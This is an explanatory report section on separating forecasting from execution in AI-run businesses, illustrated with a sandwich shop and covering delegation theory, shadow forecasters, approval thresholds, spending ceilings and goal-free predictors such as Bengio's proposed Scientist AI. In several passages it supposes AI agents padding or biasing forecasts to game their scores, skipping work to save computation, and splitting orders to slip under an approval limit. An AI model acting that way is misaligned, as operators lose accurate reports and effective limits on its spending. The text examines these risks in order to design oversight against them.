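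### When to let the forecaster decide

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein shows more generally that a decision maker should hand control to a better-informed agent, rather than ask for a report, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. If the executor already knew that demand was between 400 and 600, ordering 500 would typically miss by only 58, so the executor would do better to order 500 itself than to let a forecaster with a bias of 100 place the order.

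This supports using a combined agent, because a forecaster that places the order is also the executor. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The conflict may have been extreme in Berg's mortgage study, where loan officers were paid by volume, since the risk managers' veto appears to have helped the bank.

The result has several exceptions. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, *Accept or Reject* shows that informative advice leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision if the decision maker has no information of its own. The report can't lose much detail because it can only affect which of the two options is chosen. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that passing the report through an intermediary with the opposite bias can work better than handing over the decision.

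Another exception arises when the expert chooses what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) point out that an expert who will make the decision learns about its own ideal action, while one who only advises knows that the listener will discount such information. In the problems they identify, the adviser therefore gathers information equally useful to itself and the listener, and asking for advice works better than letting the expert decide. In a business, the forecaster would then study customers instead of whatever would justify a large order.

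People also report more honestly than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), a worker had information that a manager needed to choose among three projects. In three of four possible situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, while the worker's best project paid the manager 10 and the worker 120.

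Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, and misled the manager mainly when those interests clashed. Their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibrium would predict. Managers often kept the decision, and those who delegated allowed fewer projects when a clash was more likely. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a modest share of trusting managers can sustain honest reporting, because their presence gives even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful.

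The workers in that experiment received their information without effort. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, workers had to make an effort to become informed, and they had less incentive to do so when the manager kept the decision or monitored them closely.

### Objectives in place of pay

An AI agent earns no wage and needs no compensation for tiring work, so Schmitz's bonuses have no direct counterpart. But its training objective, or the score its operator uses to select and adjust it, can serve the same purpose as pay. If that score penalizes computation, the agent can raise its score by skipping research.

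Suppose the forecaster loses 2 points for the effort of looking up local events, and the research adds 3 points to the shop's profit. A single agent doing both jobs and scored on profit would come out 1 point ahead by looking. If the operator divides the profit equally between a forecaster and an executor, the forecaster gets only 1.5 points for the research, so it does better by guessing. The operator can instead give each agent all 3 points at no extra expense, whereas an employer would have to pay out the profit twice to give two people full credit.

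Schmitz's agents earn rents because they have no money to lose, and the 2012 paper notes that without this limit the employer could do equally well with one agent or two. An operator can freely fine its agents by subtracting points, so this model gives it little reason to prefer either design.

If an operator grades an agent on keeping costs below the agent's own forecast, the agent can score well by padding that forecast, even though it has no use for the money. Having a separate agent make the forecast would remove that incentive, but so would keeping one agent for both jobs and grading it on actual costs.

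Blurred reporting is the finding that applies most directly to autonomous business systems, because it requires only that the forecaster and executor have different objectives and that the forecaster anticipates the executor's response. There is little evidence on how much language models blur their reports in business. An operator can also reduce the bias by choosing the forecaster's objective, and can grade reports against outcomes, within the limits that apply to scoring an adviser. Crawford and Sobel's model excludes both options.

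The operator can commit the executor to a response by writing it into the software. For example, the executor might have to order whatever the forecaster reports, up to 900 units. A forecaster with a bias of 100 would then report 100 units too many on most days, and the operator would see a steady excess in the log. The operator would have to leave the excess uncorrected, because if the executor began subtracting 100, a forecaster that kept learning could add more, and the reports would become unreliable again.

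### Delay, computation and responsibility

A second agent takes time to run, whatever its objective. An extra two seconds per forecast makes no difference to a shop that orders sandwiches once a day. But a retailer that reprices 10,000 products every hour would need more than five and a half hours to make those forecasts one after another, so it would have to run at least six forecasters at once.

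The cost of computation matters most when each decision is worth little. If the forecaster uses 20,000 tokens per product a day and the operator pays $2 per million tokens, each forecast costs 4 cents. That is trivial for a product that earns $43 a day, but it is 40 percent of the profit from one that earns 10 cents a day. A simple statistical forecaster would cost much less.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how firms should group tasks into jobs when AI can do some of them, and they include the time lost in handovers. The chance that a chain of AI steps succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. If forecasting and ordering each succeed 95 percent of the time, both succeed about 90 percent of the time. A handover that works 98 percent of the time would lower that to 88 percent.

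Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the effect of adding agents varies widely with the task. The team of a planner, an actor and a checker described earlier needed two to three times the computation to match a single agent. The teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' comparison did much worse than a single agent on a planning game and much better on financial analysis. None of these teams divided the work between a forecaster and an executor, so the results give only a rough idea of that split's effects.

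Context can get lost even when the forecaster passes the executor a full probability distribution. Suppose the forecaster expects 30 customers because of a street festival, and the organizers cancel it an hour before the order goes out. An executor that received only the probabilities has no reason to connect the news with its order. The forecaster could list its main assumptions with the figures, but someone must also be assigned to recheck them before the order goes out.

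Such gaps in responsibility are easy to overlook because each agent can do its own job correctly. The website update that went back and forth between two of Skyfall's agents was a similar failure. A combined agent can also fail to check the festival, but the operator knows which agent should have done it.

For ordinary forecasting and ordering mistakes, however, the split can make responsibility clearer. Suppose the sandwich shop keeps ordering 30 when it should order 20. If the forecaster gave equal chances to demand of 20 and 30, then 30 was the right order for that forecast, and the forecaster caused the loss. If the forecaster correctly gave equal chances to 10, 20 and 30, the executor caused the loss by ordering too many. The operator can tell the two cases apart only if it kept the forecast the executor received.

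## Partial separations and when they pay

An operator that saves the forecast behind each order has taken a small step toward separating forecasting from execution. It can go further without building two fully separate agents, and most of these intermediate designs cost much less than a full separation.

### Recording the forecast first

The cheapest design keeps a single agent. Before each order, the sandwich agent uses its usual sales and cost records to estimate the probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 customers, and writes them in a log it can't edit afterward. The owner counts the queue, keeps the count where the agent can't change it, and grades the forecast against it.

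The log lets the owner tell a bad forecast from a bad order. If the agent orders 30 units because it logged a 60 percent chance of a busy day, a month is usually enough to show that the forecast was wrong. The agent would expect 18 busy days out of 30, but the owner would count about 10, a gap of three standard deviations.

However, the log can't stop the first bad order, and an agent could log one forecast and order on the basis of another. An operator can prevent that mismatch by letting a formula place the order from the logged forecast. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests having a language model supply the inputs to a standard stock formula, which calculates the order. It also tests having the formula recommend an order that the language model may override. In the sandwich shop, the formula would order the 0.6 quantile of the logged forecast. An agent that wanted to order 30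 would have to log a forecast whose 0.6 quantile was 30, and the owner would grade that forecast.

### Adding a forecaster with no authority

A shadow forecaster runs alongside the agent and logs its own forecasts, but no order depends on them. In the shop, it would read the till, the queue count and the agent's past orders. Only the owner would see both current forecasts, so the agent and the shadow forecaster couldn't copy each other.

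The owner can compare the agent's grade with the shadow's. An average Brier penalty of 0.25 on forecasts of a busy day could mean that the agent forecasts badly or that the season was hard to predict. If the shadow averages 0.22 over the same months, the agent probably had room to improve. If the owner compares the two forecasts before the order goes out, a disagreement between them can also serve as a warning. The shadow can't improve its own score by steering the executor as long as nobody acts on its forecasts, but this protection weakens once the owner starts to act on the warnings.

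An owner who investigates only disagreements between the shadow and the agent will miss any error the two share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates this problem with groups of AI workers that vote on each case. Each worker is normally wrong 20 percent of the time, but in one case out of ten a shared failure raises every worker's error rate. When the rate rose to 80 percent, checking the closest votes worked better than checking the same number of cases at random. When it rose to 90 percent, random checks worked better, leaving 9.4 percent of verdicts wrong compared with 10 percent. At that rate, unanimous groups were wrong 24 percent of the time. An owner with time for only a few investigations should therefore use some of them on days when the two forecasts agree.

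### Using another developer's model

If the shadow runs on the same model as the agent, replacing it with a different developer's model may catch more mistakes. The replacement can receive the same records, but the operator should write its prompt separately. It can catch mistakes peculiar to one model, such as consistently underestimating Friday demand, but it won't catch those that come from the records or from text both developers used in training.

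The improvement from changing the model may be too small to matter. Suppose the executor is wrong about one order in five, and the change lowers the correlation between the two agents' errors from 0.9 to 0.6. The forecaster then catches about five more errors in every hundred orders. If each error costs the sandwich shop 3.33, that is worth 16 cents a day, which would cover the extra computing but probably not the owner's time spent managing a second supplier and looking into the disagreements. For a lender whose errors cost 1,000 each, the same change would be worth 48 per loan.

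The operator also has to measure the correlation again whenever either developer replaces its model.

### Requiring approval for large decisions

An operator can let the executor act alone on small decisions and require approval for any that put more than a set amount at risk. The approver, a person or another agent, receives the proposed action, the forecast it is based on and the amount at risk.

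Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, explain why the stakes matter as well as the quality of the information. For example, an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago can reasonably use it unchecked to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. A check is worthwhile only if the result could change what the agent does. They prove that, under suitable conditions, as the loss from a mistake grows, the best choice changes from going ahead to checking first, and then to declining without a check.

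For example, the sandwich shop's records might show that an office wants a catered lunch on Friday, with a 10 percent chance that the record is out of date. Declining the job would lose 30 in profit. A phone call costs 2 in staff time and gives the right answer nine times in ten. By their formula, the agent should go ahead if a mistake would cost less than about 82, call first if it would cost between 82 and about 2,260, and decline if it would cost more, because the risk left after a reassuring call would still be too high to justify taking the job.

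Regulators recommend approval for similar reasons. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests requiring it for payments above a preset amount, irreversible actions and unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because reviewers who rarely object may be approving everything without reading it. They may also rarely object because the executor makes few mistakes, so an owner can test them by occasionally submitting a deliberately bad order.

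An approval threshold, like a cap on single orders, misses small errors that repeat. A threshold of 100 sandwiches would never stop an agent that ordered 30 every day.

Thresholds also change behavior. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that Czech public purchases clustered just below new limits under which officials could choose who was allowed to bid. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) found the same clustering in US federal contracts. Some officials reduced a purchase to stay under the limit, and others gave it up. Contracts above the limit, which faced more rules and oversight, had worse delays and cost overruns. Carril estimated that the extra rules cost about $12,800 per contract, and that officials who shared the government's aims handled more than 82 percent of purchases. He estimated that the best limit for the government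 would have been $345,000, more than twice the $150,000 then in force. If an executor is usually right, its operator should probably set a high threshold too.

Carril's evidence suggests that officials didn't evade the limit by splitting large contracts. An agent might, since it can place ten orders for 40 sandwiches as easily as one for 400. A ceiling on total spending addresses this. IMDA describes a payroll agent at the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 that can't transfer more than a total the company declares before each monthly run. That total equals base salaries plus a margin. The sandwich shop normally spends 280 a week, so its owner might set a ceiling of 350. Ordering 30 a day costs 420 a week, so the ceiling would also catch that repeated error.

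### Separating data, objective and model

The most expensive design gives the forecaster and the executor separate inputs, models and grading. In the shop, the forecaster would read the queue count, the weather and the executor's past orders. It would run on a different model from the executor and be graded only on accuracy. The executor would read costs and stock levels, and would have to base its order on the forecast.

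*Honest Agency Through Decomposed Coordination* describes a similar pattern for AI systems in general. The coordinating agent calls separate modules for all forecasts. These modules have different models, training and prompts, and can communicate with it only through a fixed format. Another component compares progress with the forecast and raises an alarm if they diverge.

This design can catch a forecast that the executor would have inflated, a mistake specific to one model, and an error caused by customers missing from the sales log. The executor can also respond to a supplier's discount that the forecaster has no information about, as long as the executor receives the full distribution.

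The fixed format makes it harder for the agents to collude, but also to pass on useful context, such as a street festival that explains a high forecast. Even with full separation, a forecaster could steer the choice of supplier to improve its accuracy score, so the operator would still need a remedy, such as making two forecasters compete.

### Predictors without goals

Some AI safety researchers want to separate prediction from action because they worry that very capable agents may pursue goals nobody gave them. They hope to get useful predictions from a system that has no goals.

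Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using large language models purely as predictors. For example, a user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask the model to predict what the researcher will have written a year later. The user would get some of the benefit of the research without asking the model to pursue a goal.

They consider self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run, a major obstacle even for a model whose only objective is the accuracy of each answer.

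One remedy Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its forecast. People would commit in advance to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and the model would predict what happens in that case. A business could adapt the idea by sealing one forecast in ten at random, having the executor act without it, and grading the forecaster only on the sealed ones. No forecast could then influence the outcome used to grade it. They are generally pessimistic about the remedy for very capable models, partly because other AI systems might predict the unread forecast and act on it anyway.

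*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after it answers, and it would keep no memory from one question to the next. It could serve as a guardrail for other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm. The system would block the action if that probability were too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The guardrail is an approval design in which the approver is a forecaster. In the sandwich shop, it might estimate the chance that an order for 400 would leave more than 300 unsold.

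*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the proposal, adds a formal safety argument. It requires that developers not reward or select a predictor for anything its deployed predictions bring about. A chain of shops following this rule could not treat a forecaster's good score with an easily predicted supplier as a reason to copy it to every branch. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through a coordinated pattern of misleading answers.

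The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. An honest forecaster that had only seen the shop sell 10 sandwiches a day could still underestimate demand. The paper also states requirements for preparing the training data but doesn't give a finished method, so the case for the design is still mostly theoretical.

### How a predictor can become part of an agent

A predictor without goals still influences the world when people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and added that when several predictions would each come true if announced, the predictor can in effect choose between them. Their 2026 design gives that choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. If the newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be accurate at 10, 60 or 90 percent, the rule could be to publish the lowest figure.

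Putting a forecaster in a loop creates a larger problem. Suppose a program asks a forecaster to predict a shop's revenue at prices of 4, 5 and 6, charges the price with the highest forecast, and repeats this every day with the latest sales data. Although the forecaster only answers questions and the program only compares numbers, together they select prices for revenue just as a combined agent would, and they can settle on a bad price for the same reasons.

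In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that asking an honest predictor which actions would achieve a goal is enough to produce a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. He now hopes to use such a predictor first as a guardrail and later to build a safe agent. The safety proof for the predictor doesn't extend to agents built around it.

Predictors can also make poor agents. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) identifies two reasons. First, a model may treat its own action as evidence of something it never observed. For example, a manager might order 30 sandwiches after hearing about a festival. A model trained on the manager's records might happen to order 30 without having heard of one, then infer from its order that there is a festival. Second, a model may choose as if its later actions will be poor, which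 makes it too cautious. Retraining the model on its own actions fixes both problems but brings back the feedback loop the separation was meant to avoid.

A business that connects a forecaster to an ordering program needs the same logs, limits and approvals as one that runs a combined agent.

### Calculating the break-even loss

Whether a separation pays depends mainly on how often the executor is wrong and how much its errors cost. It pays when

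p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·G + c + k.

Here p is the executor's error rate, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from each error, so the left side is the average loss avoided per decision. On the right, f is the share of good actions that the check blocks, G is the value of each good action, c is the cost of checking, and k is the loss from what the interface leaves out.

Suppose the executor is wrong 20 percent of the time and the check blocks 5 percent of good actions, each worth 100. Each decision also costs 2 to check and loses 10 at the interface. The right side is then 4 + 2 + 10 = 16. If the two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the forecaster catches 32 percent of the executor's errors, and the split pays when an error costs more than 16 / (0.2 × 0.32) = 250. If their errors are independent, the forecaster catches 80 percent and the break-even loss falls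 to 100.

Most of the cost in this example comes from the interface. If the forecaster handed over everything the executor needed, k would fall to zero and the break-even loss at a catch rate of 32 percent would be 94. Improving the interface would therefore help slightly more than making the errors independent.

A shadow forecaster avoids the interface loss because the executor still uses its own forecast. With an error correlation of 0.6, the two forecasts disagree in about 13 percent of cases. If the owner spends 20 investigating each disagreement and always finds the right answer, the total cost is 4.56 per decision and the break-even loss is 71.

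*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured several of these inputs in simulated customer service for a retailer. The checker ran on the executor's own model and read no more than the last eight messages. It rejected 61 percent of failed tasks and 17 percent of successful ones, and cost less than a cent per task. About 60 percent of the tasks it checked had failed. At that failure rate, and with no interface loss, the check pays if a failure costs more than about a fifth of what a success is worth. If 5 percent of tasks failed and the checker performed the same, a failure would have to cost about five and a half times what a success is worth. A check may therefore stop paying as the executor becomes more reliable. The checker also ran only after the task ended, so it couldn't reverse a refund that had already gone out.

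In the sandwich shop, checking every order isn't worthwhile. Suppose one order in five is for 30 when it should be for 20, which loses 3.33, and an independent forecaster catches 80 percent of these errors. The check saves 0.53 a day. Suppose it also blocks 5 percent of good orders, leaving the shop with a standing order of 10, which loses 13.33 each time. The blocked orders lose 0.53 a day, which cancels the saving even before the cost of the checking is included.

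But an agent that orders 30 every day for a year loses about 1,217. For an error that repeats, L should be the total loss before somebody would have noticed without a check. The owner needs to check the ordering pattern only once a month. Very large orders also justify a check, because they are more likely to be wrong. If 90 percent of orders above 40 are mistakes and the forecaster catches 80 percent of errors, the break-even loss in the main example falls from 100 to about 17.

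### Measuring the inputs

A business can estimate most of these inputs from its own records.

| Input | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Error rate, p | Compare logged forecasts and orders with outcomes |
| Share caught, d | Run the checker on past decisions, or plant known errors |
| Loss per error, L | Add up what past errors cost before somebody noticed |
| Good actions blocked, f | Let a random few of the blocked actions go ahead |
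| Value of a good action, G | Average the profit from similar actions |
| Cost of checking, c | Add the computing bill to the reviewers' time |
| Interface loss, k | Replay the same days with and without the interface |

A bad result isn't necessarily an error. An order of 20 on a slow day loses money compared with an order of 10, but it was still the right order. The error rate should include only orders that a better forecast or a correct calculation would have changed.

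Estimating the share of errors caught takes more data than estimating the error rate. With 250 past decisions, a business can measure an error rate of 20 percent to within about 5 percentage points. Only about 50 of those decisions would be errors, so if the measured catch rate is 32 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 45 percent. In the main example, the break-even loss could then be anywhere from 178 to 421. Planting errors produces more cases faster, provided they resemble the executor's own mistakes.

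To find out how many good actions the check blocks, the business has to let some blocked actions proceed, as a lender does when it approves a hold-out group of applicants it would otherwise reject. The business can afford to do this with sandwiches, but not with an order that could bankrupt the shop.

The loss per error is usually the hardest input to estimate, because a few rare errors may account for most of it and may not have happened yet. Capping the size of an order is often better than estimating those losses precisely. If the shop never orders more than 40 sandwiches, it can't lose more than 80 on a single order. That is below the break-even loss of 100 in the main example, so a shop with those costs and that cap wouldn't gain from a full split to catch one-off ordering mistakes.
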